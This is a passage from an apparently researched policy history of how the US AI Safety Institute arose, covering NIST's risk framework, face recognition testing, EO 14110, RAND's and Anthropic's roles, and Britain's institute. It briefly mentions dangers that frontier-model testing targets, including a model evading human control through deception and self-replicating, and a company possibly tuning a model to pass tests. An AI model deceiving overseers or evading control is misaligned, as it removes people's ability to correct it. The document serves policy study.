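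NIST also took smaller edits from the Berkeley group. The group had proposed changing "use" to "use (or abuse/misuse)" in a passage on attacks, and it had rewritten the opening of a sentence on tracking new risks. Both changes are in the final version, the second word for word. NIST was just as willing to borrow from industry. Amazon Web Services had drafted a paragraph about how companies that build AI and companies that deploy it can see risk differently, and 21 consecutive words of it appear in the AI RMF. Amazon objected to the "alarmist tone" of a passage on bias but did not ask NIST to change the one on catastrophic risk, perhaps because voluntary advice that each company applies to itself is little burden. NIST's drafting process was open to anyone who sent in usable text. The safety groups got words into the document because they sent good drafts, and they didn't need special influence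 over the agency to do so.

In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues at Berkeley (2022) assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write detailed guidance on catastrophic risk, so they wrote some for it. They divided it into small, separate pieces so that NIST could reject one and still use the others. They also recommended a supplement for general-purpose AI, several months before ChatGPT appeared. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with the safety community, Barrett described the AI RMF and related standards as a main focus and offered to talk to others who were preparing comments.

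Even so, Barrett and colleagues got less than they wanted. After NIST released version 1.0, they noted that it still treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge to be aware of than as a subject for detailed guidance. Their motives were also mixed. An earlier submission, from UC Berkeley (2021), gave threats to democracy and human rights as much weight as global catastrophes, so it is debatable how much of the group's work to credit to the safety community.

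Without any of these people, NIST would still have published the AI RMF, because Congress had ordered it to. The framework would probably have had the same four functions but less advice on catastrophic risk. The comments were mostly about what NIST should tell other organisations to do. FLI went further and asked NIST to invest more in AI safety research, but that is not the same as proposing a government team to test frontier models.

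### The generative AI working group

On 22 June 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Raimondo announced that NIST would set up a public working group on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. More than 2,500 people eventually joined. The group's first task was to help NIST adapt the AI RMF to generative AI, and it focused on governance, tracing the origin of content, testing before deployment, and reporting incidents.

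This is good evidence that NIST would have produced guidance on generative AI without the institute. The group started more than four months before the institute was announced, and ChatGPT was an obvious source of demand for its work. NIST had also planned since its 2021 concept paper to write "profiles" that apply the framework to particular technologies. Barrett and colleagues had suggested one for general-purpose AI, but by mid-2023 NIST had little need for the suggestion.

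The group discussed testing before deployment, but its purpose was to advise on how organisations should test their own systems. With 2,500 volunteers and membership open to the public, it was well suited to collecting opinions on that subject, but it could not have handled a company's unreleased model or a confidential set of questions about biological weapons.

### How NIST tests face recognition

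NIST does run its own tests on other kinds of AI, and face recognition is the best example. It began its series of vendor tests in 2000. Companies and university laboratories from around the world send in software, which NIST runs on its own computers for free. The developers do not hand over their source code, and NIST does not show them the test photographs, so they cannot tune their software to them. The photographs come from sources such as visa applications and police mugshots.

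In the simplest test, the software compares two photographs and scores how similar the faces are. A score above a certain threshold counts as a match. The software can wrongly match photographs of two different people, which is called a false match, or fail to match two photographs of the same person, which is called a false non-match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so NIST can't compare products fairly by looking at only one kind of error. It may, for instance, set each product's threshold so that only one in a million pairs of different people match, and then count how often the product fails to match photographs of the same person. NIST publishes the results under each developer's name and updates them as new software arrives.

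These tests have influenced public debate. In December 2019 the NIST researchers Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka reported on 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. They used about 18 million photographs from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, showing more than 8 million people. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces.

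Fears of an AI catastrophe played no part in the face recognition programme. The programme shows that NIST could persuade companies to submit products voluntarily, protect confidential data and publish findings that embarrassed an industry. Some of the software was still in prototype, so NIST also had experience with technology that was not yet on sale.

Testing a frontier model differs from testing face recognition in important ways. A face recognition product is small enough for its developer to send to NIST, whereas developers of frontier models guard them closely and usually let outsiders use them only over a connection to the company's own computers. Whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon also has no simple answer, unlike whether two photographs show the same person. Companies can advertise a good result in face recognition, but a high score on a test of dangerous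 abilities is bad news, and publishing the details could help someone misuse the model.

The government also buys face recognition technology for police and border control, so it needed to know which products worked. The security agencies would be the closest equivalent to these customers for tests of hacking or biological weapons. If they had wanted such tests badly enough, they might have asked NIST for them or done the work themselves. NIST's record makes it a plausible place for a testing body, but we can't tell from that record who would have asked for one.

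### What NIST still lacked in October 2023

| What a frontier-model testing body needs | What NIST had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to unreleased models | The legal power to make research agreements, and experience with unreleased face recognition software | An access agreement with a frontier developer |
| Staff who can test for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities | Experts in computer security and in chemical and biological measurement | A team that tested language models for these dangers |
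| Secure computing | Systems for running companies' software on confidential photographs | Systems set up to test unreleased frontier models |
| Links to security agencies | Long cooperation with the National Security Agency on cryptography, and with the FBI and Homeland Security on face recognition | A joint arrangement for testing frontier models |

The table only partly supports the claim that the institute was a natural extension of NIST's work. NIST had something relevant in every row, which few other civilian agencies could match, but it had not yet combined these into a capacity to test frontier models. Kelly was still describing this as a new capability in June 2024, which suggests that much remained to be done.

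NIST could close some of these gaps more easily than others. Seven leading companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would allow outside testing, so NIST could expect them to at least consider a request for access. Other agencies had biologists and hackers they could lend. The scarcest experts were probably those who knew both how language models work and how to look for dangerous abilities in them, and in 2023 many of them worked at AI companies or in the safety community.

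NIST's habits were also poorly suited to this kind of work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute (USAISI) Workshop on Collaboration* records a November 2023 workshop for prospective members of the institute's consortium, where the agency called the AI RMF its "touchstone" and said "the solution cannot be secret". Openness makes sense for an agency that writes standards, because companies are more likely to follow rules whose reasoning they can check, but a team that examines unreleased models for ways to build weapons has to keep a good deal secret.

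This record fits the hypothesis that the safety community made little difference to the creation of the office and its guidance. Congress had given NIST the mandate, the AI RMF was finished and the working group was under way, so an office that wrote voluntary guidance on generative AI needed little more than a name and a budget. The record is consistent with all four hypotheses about testing. NIST had the means to begin testing, but its public work before October 2023 includes no plan to test frontier models itself. If the government had such a plan independent of the safety community, it was more likely at the White House or in the security agencies.

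### What NIST's other programmes went on to do

NIST continued to work on AI outside the institute after 2023, and its later programmes give some idea of what its ordinary methods lead to. In July 2024 it published the generative AI profile, which the working group had helped with and which EO 14110 had by then also required. The profile covers 12 risks, including the risk that AI could make it easier to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST's ordinary guidance therefore included some of the dangers that the institute tested for, although the executive order had by then directed NIST's attention to them.

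In May 2024, NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which also runs the face recognition tests, announced a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). It combines tests of a model, attempts to make it misbehave and trials with ordinary users. In one pilot exercise, an AI system had to discuss television shows without giving away the plot. The plot stood in for confidential information, so outside teams could take part without anyone handling dangerous material. As with face recognition, developers volunteered their systems and NIST measured them by a common method.

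*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade how well models perform in selected areas. If CAISI runs it, the platform is a product of the institute and is not evidence of what would have happened without the institute. If the Information Technology Laboratory runs it, the platform shows that NIST's ordinary work eventually leads to government tests of general AI models. The name weakly suggests the laboratory, since NIST calls its face recognition programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation.

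On the reading most favourable to NIST, the laboratory would have reached this point about two years and nine months after the government announced the institute, with a platform that grades performance and was not built to search for dangerous abilities. This may exaggerate how slow and cautious NIST would have been on its own. The institute was testing models for hacking and biological weapons capabilities from 2024, so the rest of NIST had little reason to do the same work.

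## The 2023 record: proposals, drafters and participants' accounts

If the government had its own plan to test frontier models, the White House is the most likely place to find it. Biden's staff negotiated with the leading AI companies in the spring and summer of 2023 and then wrote EO 14110. Most of their drafts and emails are still private, so the public evidence consists of proposals from outsiders, the texts the White House released, and interviews with a few of the people involved.

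### Who proposed a government testing body

Anthropic's April 2023 memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST*, is the closest thing to a public blueprint for the institute. Anthropic asked Congress to give NIST's AI programmes $15 million more than they received in 2023, along with 22 extra posts, which would have roughly doubled their staff. NIST itself had requested only $5 million and about 11 posts.

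Anthropic suggested that NIST could use this money to build a version of its face recognition tests for large language models. Developers could voluntarily put a model through a central set of tests before releasing it, to catch problems early and compare the model with the best ones available.

The institute later worked much like this. It belonged to NIST, depended on companies' consent and tested models before release. But Anthropic was asking for a bigger budget for existing programmes, not a new institute. Its main worry in the memo was that language models could develop harmful behaviour that nobody noticed until the public was using them, and the memo mentions neither biological weapons nor hacking. Anthropic also modelled its proposal on NIST's own work, so someone at NIST could have had the same idea.

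Anthropic had been making this case for some time. The memo cites *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, a 2021 paper by Jess Whittlestone and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (Anthropic, 2023), a blog post that accompanied the memo, refers to the company's earlier Senate testimony in favour of more funding for NIST. In June, Anthropic (2023) told another Commerce agency that no robust process existed for evaluating advanced AI, and recommended an auditing framework that government agencies could use.

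Clark admitted that it was "a little weird" for an AI company to lobby for a measurement agency's budget, according to VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*. He argued that without public money, industry alone would decide how to measure AI, because only industry was paying for the work. He also hoped the memo would persuade other companies and academics to publish similar proposals.

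Some of the best-connected people in the safety community were asking for other things. Jason Matheny runs RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US government for 75 years. His *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) made eight recommendations to a Senate committee in March, none of them for a body to test models. They included working with NIST on international standards, keeping track of powerful computing hardware and considering a regulatory framework for AI.

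A month later Matheny's colleague Jeff Alstott circulated a licensing plan that would require companies to get the government's permission to work on advanced AI. He claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley also included licensing in a legislative framework that year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

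A licensing regulator would have been far more powerful than the institute. Officials may have settled on voluntary tests as a compromise after hearing demands for licensing. In that case, the safety community influenced the outcome without proposing it. Or officials may have agreed on voluntary tests in their own negotiations with the companies.

### The voluntary commitments

Ben Buchanan, then the White House special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024) that Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris brought the heads of leading AI companies to the White House in May 2023 to discuss what the companies might promise. On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their pledges. Under the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies must check that a product is safe before the public can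 use it.

The most relevant pledge was to red-team models, testing them internally and externally for misuse, risks to society and national security dangers such as biological and cyber threats, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Another law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), described the testing as "conducted in part by independent experts". The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the pledges that mentioned particular systems covered only models more powerful than any then available.

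On these descriptions, the tester did not have to be the government. An independent expert could be a university laboratory, a security consultancy or a non-profit such as METR. Buchanan similarly says that the companies had agreed to independent red-teaming and to publishing reports on each major model, and that they did not send those reports to the White House first. The commitments therefore created work for outside testers that a government institute could later take on.

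The White House would probably have obtained some pledges of this kind without the safety community's advocacy. ChatGPT had made AI a political priority, and the president's staff called the meeting. Buchanan said that the administration had been working on AI since 2021, and recalled that Biden had been struck by a fake video of himself that he could not tell from a real one. The pledges also covered bias and discrimination, which other campaigners had worked on for years.

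### The text of EO 14110

Buchanan said in June 2024 that the institute "came out of the executive order", but section 4 of the order, which covers the safety and security of AI, does not mention an AI safety institute.

Biden ordered NIST to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI and to start work on benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity (Federal Register, 2023). NIST also had to write guidelines to help developers red-team their own models and help provide testing environments. Two days later, Commerce gave the institute very similar tasks. NIST could have completed all of them without testing a frontier model itself.

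Biden's clearest instruction to build tests for dangerous capabilities went to the Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. The department had 270 days to plan tools for evaluating whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats, and it was to build them as far as its budget allowed. Someone who had read only section 4 of his executive order might have expected the government's main testing body to be at the Department of Energy, not NIST.

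Companies developing the largest models also had to give the government the results of their own red-teaming. Until NIST wrote its guidelines, these reports had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of AI to influence events, and the possibility of a model replicating itself. The order's definition of a dangerous model includes one that could evade human control through deception. Fears of self-replication and deception are much more typical of the safety community than of security agencies, so these provisions are the clearest traces of the community's ideas in the text. They are evidence that the community influenced which dangers the government asked about, and therefore the form of its AI policy.

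Section 2 of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a statement of principles near the beginning, contains the order's closest reference to a testing body. It calls for "policies, institutions, and, as appropriate, other mechanisms" to test AI systems before people use them. An official who wanted an institute could have cited this phrase, but it doesn't specify which institution should do the testing or whether it should be new.

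The drafters did create a new body in Section 4, an AI Safety and Security Board to advise the Department of Homeland Security. They may have left out the institute because Commerce could open an office inside NIST without a presidential order. Or perhaps nobody had decided on an institute when the drafters finished the text. The UK announced its own only four days before Biden signed, which makes this explanation easier to believe.

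The Department of Commerce said it was establishing the institute "At the Direction of President Biden", and MeriTalk reported that the institute would support the duties the order had given Commerce. Buchanan's remark is therefore fair if it means that the institute was Commerce's way of carrying out the order, but misleading if it means that the order required one.

### RAND's part in section 4

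RAND does not deny contributing to the order, but its critics say it contributed much more than it admits. In December 2023, according to VentureBeat, Politico reported that RAND researchers had been key influences on the order's requirements for AI companies. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others. Many effective altruists worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Politico described Matheny and Alstott as well-known effective altruists.

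Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the grants provided $5.5 million for research on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, and that Matheny could decide how to spend both.

The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, its senior Republican. Cruz wrote that Matheny had said openly, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Citing Politico, he also wrote that Alstott and others at RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. Cruz regarded the order as a step towards censorship and wanted to discredit it, so his letter is more useful as a guide to what others had reported than as independent evidence.

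A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some of the provisions. RAND also said that its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions, and that Open Philanthropy's money did not affect its AI recommendations. Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre that Open Philanthropy had helped fund, told VentureBeat that Politico's article had a "conspiratorial tone" and that advising policymakers "is literally what we do". Nevo said the centre was not directly involved in the order.

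Cruz also claimed that the order "captures all six" recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee. Alstott (2023) presented them in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* on 19 September, about six weeks before Biden signed the order. Section 4 of the order supports only part of Cruz's claim. Alstott wanted owners of large computing clusters to report them to the government, and the order required this. Alstott also suggested security rules for models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the order used the same threshold to decide which companies had to report on their models. The order included milder versions of two proposals for screening purchases of synthetic DNA. But section 4 does not include Alstott's proposed safe harbour, in which companies could share safety problems.

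The recommendation closest to a testing body is also missing. Alstott wanted an independent assessment of every frontier model before training, during training and before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, with the option to delay release if a model was not safe enough. Section 4 required companies that tested their models to report the results, but they did not need an independent assessment or anyone's approval to release them. The institute later carried out independent assessments but had no power to delay a release.

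Even the matching number is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. The White House was already preparing an order in July, and RAND was helping with it at some point before October, so the figure Alstott gave in September may already have been in the draft, whoever first suggested it.

RAND clearly contributed to the order, but it is much less clear that it helped bring about the institute. That depends on whether its staff wrote the paragraphs on testing at NIST and the Department of Energy, and whether someone else would otherwise have written similar ones. For the NIST paragraphs, the White House had plenty of other material to draw on. The July commitments already covered red-teaming for biological and cyber threats, and NIST's working group on generative AI had been discussing testing before deployment since the summer.

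### Ben Buchanan's route to the White House

Buchanan was one of the order's chief architects, according to Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford who worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025. Reich (2025) described the institute's origins in a talk to AI safety researchers, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*.

Buchanan had come to the White House from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose founding director was Matheny. While working in the White House between March 2021 and June 2022, Matheny hired Buchanan under a law that lets universities lend staff to the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. CSET depended almost entirely on funding from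 Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had complied with the law and ethics requirements and had reported only to Biden and the president's senior aides. He added that presidents of both parties had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner itself pointed out that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a link to a donor doesn't show that the donor dictated anyone's views.

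It is hard to say whether Buchanan belongs to the safety community. His route into government suggests that he does, since a prominent effective altruist recruited him from a centre that the community's main funder paid for. His motives fit less well, because before entering government he wrote about cybersecurity and argued that computing power would decide the competition with China. In the White House he helped to restrict exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. He told the Washington Examiner that throughout his career he had worked to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe.

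This matters most in the counterfactual that removes people whom the community placed in government. If Buchanan counts as one of them, the order would have lacked one of its main authors. But he was writing about machine learning for policymakers at Harvard in about 2016, before CSET existed, so the White House might have hired him as an AI adviser anyway.

### What the participants have said

Elizabeth Kelly was better placed than most to know how the institute began. She worked on the order as an official at the National Economic Council, and told CSIS she was "one of the driving forces" behind it. In a Commerce Department notice, Biden's national economic adviser, Lael Brainard, called her a key contributor to the order's design.

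Kelly traced the institute's "origin story" to a division of labour within the order. One part promoted innovation, and another dealt with uses of AI such as lending and hiring, which existing regulators could already oversee. In her account, frontier models were so new that they needed a more flexible body, so they became the institute's subject. Officials could have noticed this gap without help from the safety community. But Kelly was running the institute when she said this, and a director has good reason to present her office as the logical result of the president's policy. She also explained the institute's purpose without identifying who first suggested it.

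Buchanan had also worked on the order, and in June 2024 he described the institute mainly as a standards body. He said it would study what makes AI systems safe and issue guidance on testing them. That guidance would influence what the government asked companies under the Defense Production Act, the wartime law behind the order's reporting rules. He also said companies had promised early access to their systems so that the institute could begin testing them that summer.

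By December, Trump had won the election and promised to revoke the order. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan now emphasised that companies worked with the institute "on a 100 percent voluntary basis" and that it imposed no rules. This was accurate, but it was also the best argument for persuading the next administration to keep the institute.

As Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo probably knew a great deal about the decision, but the evidence from her department is mostly press releases. According to the department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, NIST launched the institute at Biden's direction. A year after Biden signed the order, the department listed the institute among the things it had done since then. Departments routinely credit the president this way, regardless of who had the idea.

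Reich gave the most specific account. He said the companies had agreed in 2023 to let the government test their newest models before release, mainly for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyberattack risks, but also for the ability to self-replicate. By his account, the government then created the institute chiefly to design and run those tests. If he is right, testing was part of the plan from the beginning and did not depend on whom the institute later hired.

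Reich's version is hard to reconcile with lawyers' summaries of the commitments at the time, in which the companies promised outside testing but not necessarily testing by the government. The companies may have promised more in private than in public. Reich may also have assumed that the 2024 access agreements, which the institute negotiated while he worked there, were already part of the 2023 bargain. He joined five months after the announcement and told his audience that he had no direct insight into the negotiations.

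If Reich was biased, it was probably toward crediting the community. He had served on the board of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, when Open Philanthropy grew out of it, and he was speaking to people who would have been pleased to hear that their community had created the institute. He credited the White House and the companies instead. Since his knowledge was second-hand, his account is only modest evidence against the community's importance.

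### What the companies had to gain

Reich thought the commitments had been easy to negotiate because they were in the companies' interest. A company that lets the government test its models can say it is "not grading our own homework". If one of those models later contributes to a disaster, the company can point to the tests in its defence. Kelly made the related argument to CSIS that a serious accident could be one of the biggest obstacles to innovation.

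Buchanan described a more practical benefit. Employees of AI companies had told him they knew little about how AI might interact with biology, while the government had experts who had long studied biological threats. Private auditors would have struggled to offer the same help, since some of this knowledge is secret.

The companies would have had these motives without outside advocates or placed staff. If the motives were strong enough, the companies would have accepted government tests anyway, which makes it more plausible that the safety community made no difference. Company self-interest is a better rival explanation than NIST's earlier work in this respect, because it accounts for access to unreleased models, which NIST could not supply by itself.

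A company's willingness to take part in tests does not explain why the government set up a body to run them. Most of the companies could have kept the promises they made in July by hiring outside experts. The companies also wanted different things from the government. Altman, for example, favoured licensing, but Clark did not. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would protect the leading companies from new competitors. An institute that ran voluntary tests offered no such protection, although it might have helped companies that hoped to avoid stricter rules.

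The companies' later actions suggest that their interest was real but limited. Fifteen had made the voluntary commitments by June 2024, but when Buchanan discussed access agreements that December, he named only OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute had hardly any staff before April 2024, which explains some of the delay, and not all 15 companies built frontier models. But Google and Meta did, and Buchanan did not mention either as having signed.

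Anthropic's memo is the clearest case of a company asking for government tests. If company staff are excluded from the safety community, the memo counts as evidence of the companies' influence, though Clark and his colleagues may have written it mainly out of fear of catastrophe. Its wording doesn't show whether they did, because Anthropic was writing for the congressional subcommittees that control NIST's budget and would have stressed innovation and competitiveness either way.

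### The missing link between a proposal and the decision

None of these documents contains a proposal from the safety community for this institute that an official then adopted. Nor do they include anything like NIST's concept paper for the AI RMF, which reused whole phrases from the Future of Life Institute. The main features of the institute's later testing appear in the 2023 documents, but no single document has all of them.

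| | Anthropic's memo, April | Voluntary commitments, July | Alstott's testimony, September | EO 14110, section 4, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | NIST | Companies and outside experts | An independent assessor | Companies, with guidance from NIST; the Department of Energy builds its own tools |
| Voluntary for companies | Yes | Yes | No | Testing yes, reporting no |
| Tests before release | Yes | Yes | Yes, and earlier | Not required |
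| Covers hacking and biological weapons | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new institute at NIST | No | No | No | No |

An official who knew these documents could have designed the institute by combining ideas from them, without anyone having proposed the whole. If that happened, several people contributed, and the absence of any one of them might have changed little.

The safety community's input came early enough to have contributed to the institute's creation. Anthropic published its memo six months before the institute was announced, and RAND's staff were advising the White House before Biden signed the executive order. But NIST's own work and the companies' commitments also came early enough, so timing alone doesn't show that the safety community's input was necessary.

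The lack of conclusive proof is also weak evidence, especially because the papers most likely to contain it are closed. Congress and the think tanks also produced many AI proposals in 2023, and one may resemble the institute more closely than Anthropic's memo does. The participants' failure to credit outsiders is weak evidence too, since officials seldom credit them when explaining a president's decision.

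The order's instructions to the Department of Energy might have led it to build its own testing body if NIST had never tested models for dangers such as biological weapons. But those instructions are in section 4, which RAND reportedly helped to draft. Until we know who wrote them, we can't assume they would have existed without the safety community.

The White House's drafts could settle much of this. By law, most presidential records stay closed to public requests for five years after a president leaves office, so most of Biden's will be closed until January 2030. The most useful document would be the earliest draft or memo that mentions an institute. If an official with no ties to the safety community wrote it before RAND became involved, the case that the institute needed the community would be much weaker. If the institute was first mentioned in something that RAND or Anthropic sent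 to the White House, that would be close to the conclusive evidence that is now missing.

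## The UK institute and those of other countries

American officials may have taken the idea for the institute from a public announcement, though the White House's papers will stay closed for years. On 26 October 2023, six days before the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a British AI Safety Institute with a similar purpose. If the Americans simply copied the British, it hardly matters that no safety group in Washington had proposed the institute. But the safety community was active in London too, so the Americans could have copied Britain in the community's absence only if Sunak would have created his institute without it.

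### How Britain got its institute

The British government's first plan was mostly about economic growth. In March 2023 it announced a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and on 24 April it gave the taskforce £100 million. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would build "sovereign" British capability, pay for infrastructure and public service procurement, and start pilots in public services within six months. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop, but the announcement contained no plan for the government to test models for dangerous abilities. Pieters (2023) judged the next day, in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce* on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the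 main motive was to speed up growth.

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at Downing Street. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* reports that Sunak had not publicly acknowledged such a threat before. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he also persuaded all three to let the taskforce test their models before release. He announced this on 12 June.

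Six days later the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named safety research as a key focus for the taskforce in the months before an international summit that Sunak was planning for the autumn. The shift to safety was complete by September, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published a progress report that announced its new name, described its mission as evaluating risk at the frontier of AI, and did not mention the pilots in public services.

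Sunak announced the institute in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the second day the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which would test models before and after their release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

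| 2023 | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | The government announces £100 million for the taskforce | |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies | |
| 12 June | Sunak announces early access to their models | |
| 18 June | Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce | |
| 22 June | | Raimondo announces NIST's working group on generative AI |
| 21 July | | Seven companies make voluntary commitments |
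| 7 September | The taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce | |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the UK institute | Vice President Kamala Harris confirms that she will attend the summit |
| 30 October | | Biden signs EO 14110 |
| 1 November | The summit opens | The administration announces the US institute |
| 2 November | The taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute | NIST invites organisations to join the consortium |

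The companies had promised the British "early or priority access", but nobody had agreed what that meant. According to TIME, British officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused to share the weights, their most valuable property, and officials soon realised that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

A company that hosts its own model could watch the tests, and some researchers worried that it might then adjust the model to pass them. The companies therefore agreed not to keep logs, and the testers agreed not to type in anything classified. A tester could ask about a harmless virus to learn whether a model could help someone work with a dangerous one. By January 2025 the UK institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their release. A government that started later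 could copy these arrangements, which is one reason to think the British example made an American institute easier to build.

### The argument that the British example was enough

This argument holds even if no one involved listened to an American safety advocate. Biden was sending two senior members of his administration to a summit on AI safety, and they needed something to announce. Britain's AI industry attracted less than a tenth as much investment as America's, so the White House was unlikely to let Britain alone test American models. Sunak had provided a name and a purpose that officials in a hurry could adopt.

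There is good evidence that the summit served as a deadline. Aides often remark that Harris "doesn't like to come empty handed", according to Politico's report from London, reposted in the Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024). Several officials told Politico that she had pushed the administration to finish the executive order and have announcements ready. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) presented a series of AI initiatives as part of her visit.

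This explains the date of the American announcement better than its content. Harris would have had plenty to announce even without an institute. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*, she also brought draft rules for the government's own use of AI, a declaration on military AI and a philanthropic initiative.

Press coverage of the summit describes rivalry between the United States and the UK. Harris's aides told Politico that she meant to present the American approach as the blueprint for every country, including the UK. She gave her main speech at the American embassy in London on the day the summit opened. Anand Menon, who directs a British think tank, complained that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit", according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023).

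Some journalists thought the United States was copying the UK. *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'* (Stickings, 2023) called the US institute an imitation of Sunak's, and a Financial Times column said the United States would "emulate the British example". The UK did announce its institute first, which supports this view, but the US government could have decided to create its own long before announcing it.

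A British official gave Bloomberg a different account, saying that the United States had told Britain "months ago" that it planned its own institute and had timed the announcement for the summit. If so, the Americans had the plan before Sunak's speech, and probably before Biden's staff finished EO 14110. Indecision would then do little to explain why the order doesn't mention an institute. The official had a reason to say this, since reporters were asking about a quarrel between allies. But on 2 November, the day after the US institute was announced, the UK government announced a partnership with it and published a statement from Raimondo promising to work "in lockstep". The two governments must have talked beforehand, though a week might have been enough to arrange this.

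Even if the official was right, the Americans may have copied the taskforce, which had been working on safety since June. Sunak visited Washington that month to seek Biden's support for the summit, so American officials knew early what Britain was planning. The evidence fits coordination between allies, with some competition for publicity, better than it fits last-minute imitation.

Raimondo did not credit the British with the idea. In Raimondo (2023), *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, she welcomed the UK institute and then said that the United States would create its own "to fulfill priorities of the Executive Order". If her department was copying Britain in November 2023, it copied the name but left out much of the substance. Hogarth reported to the prime minister and was hiring researchers to test models, whereas Raimondo was announcing little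 more than a standards office.

British influence is easier to see in what the American institute did next. In April 2024 the two countries agreed to develop tests together and exchange staff, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. By June, Kelly was planning direct tests, and the first test the institute published was a joint one with Britain. This suggests that Britain helped turn a standards office into a testing body, unless Reich is right that the Americans had planned to test models all along.

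The British example can't have been enough by itself, because all the other governments at Bletchley saw it too. Japan and Canada sent warm statements for the British institute's launch, Germany said it was "interestedly taking notice", and Singapore agreed to work with the British on testing. Only the United States announced a new institute at the summit. The United States also had most of the leading AI companies, a new executive order and an agency with experience of testing software. The companies weren't pushing for a second institute. Politico reported that they worried in private that more and more such bodies would want to inspect their technology.

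The UK could have provided a backup route to an American institute only if Britain had created its own institute without the safety community and the United States had then followed. To use invented figures, if the first had a 60% chance and the second, given the first, a 50% chance, the British route would have had a 30% chance of producing an American institute, though the 60% is harder to defend than the 50%.

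### Who influenced Sunak

Sunak traces the institute to the May meeting with the company heads. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he recalls that they told him AI was accelerating at a pace that "was surprising even to them".

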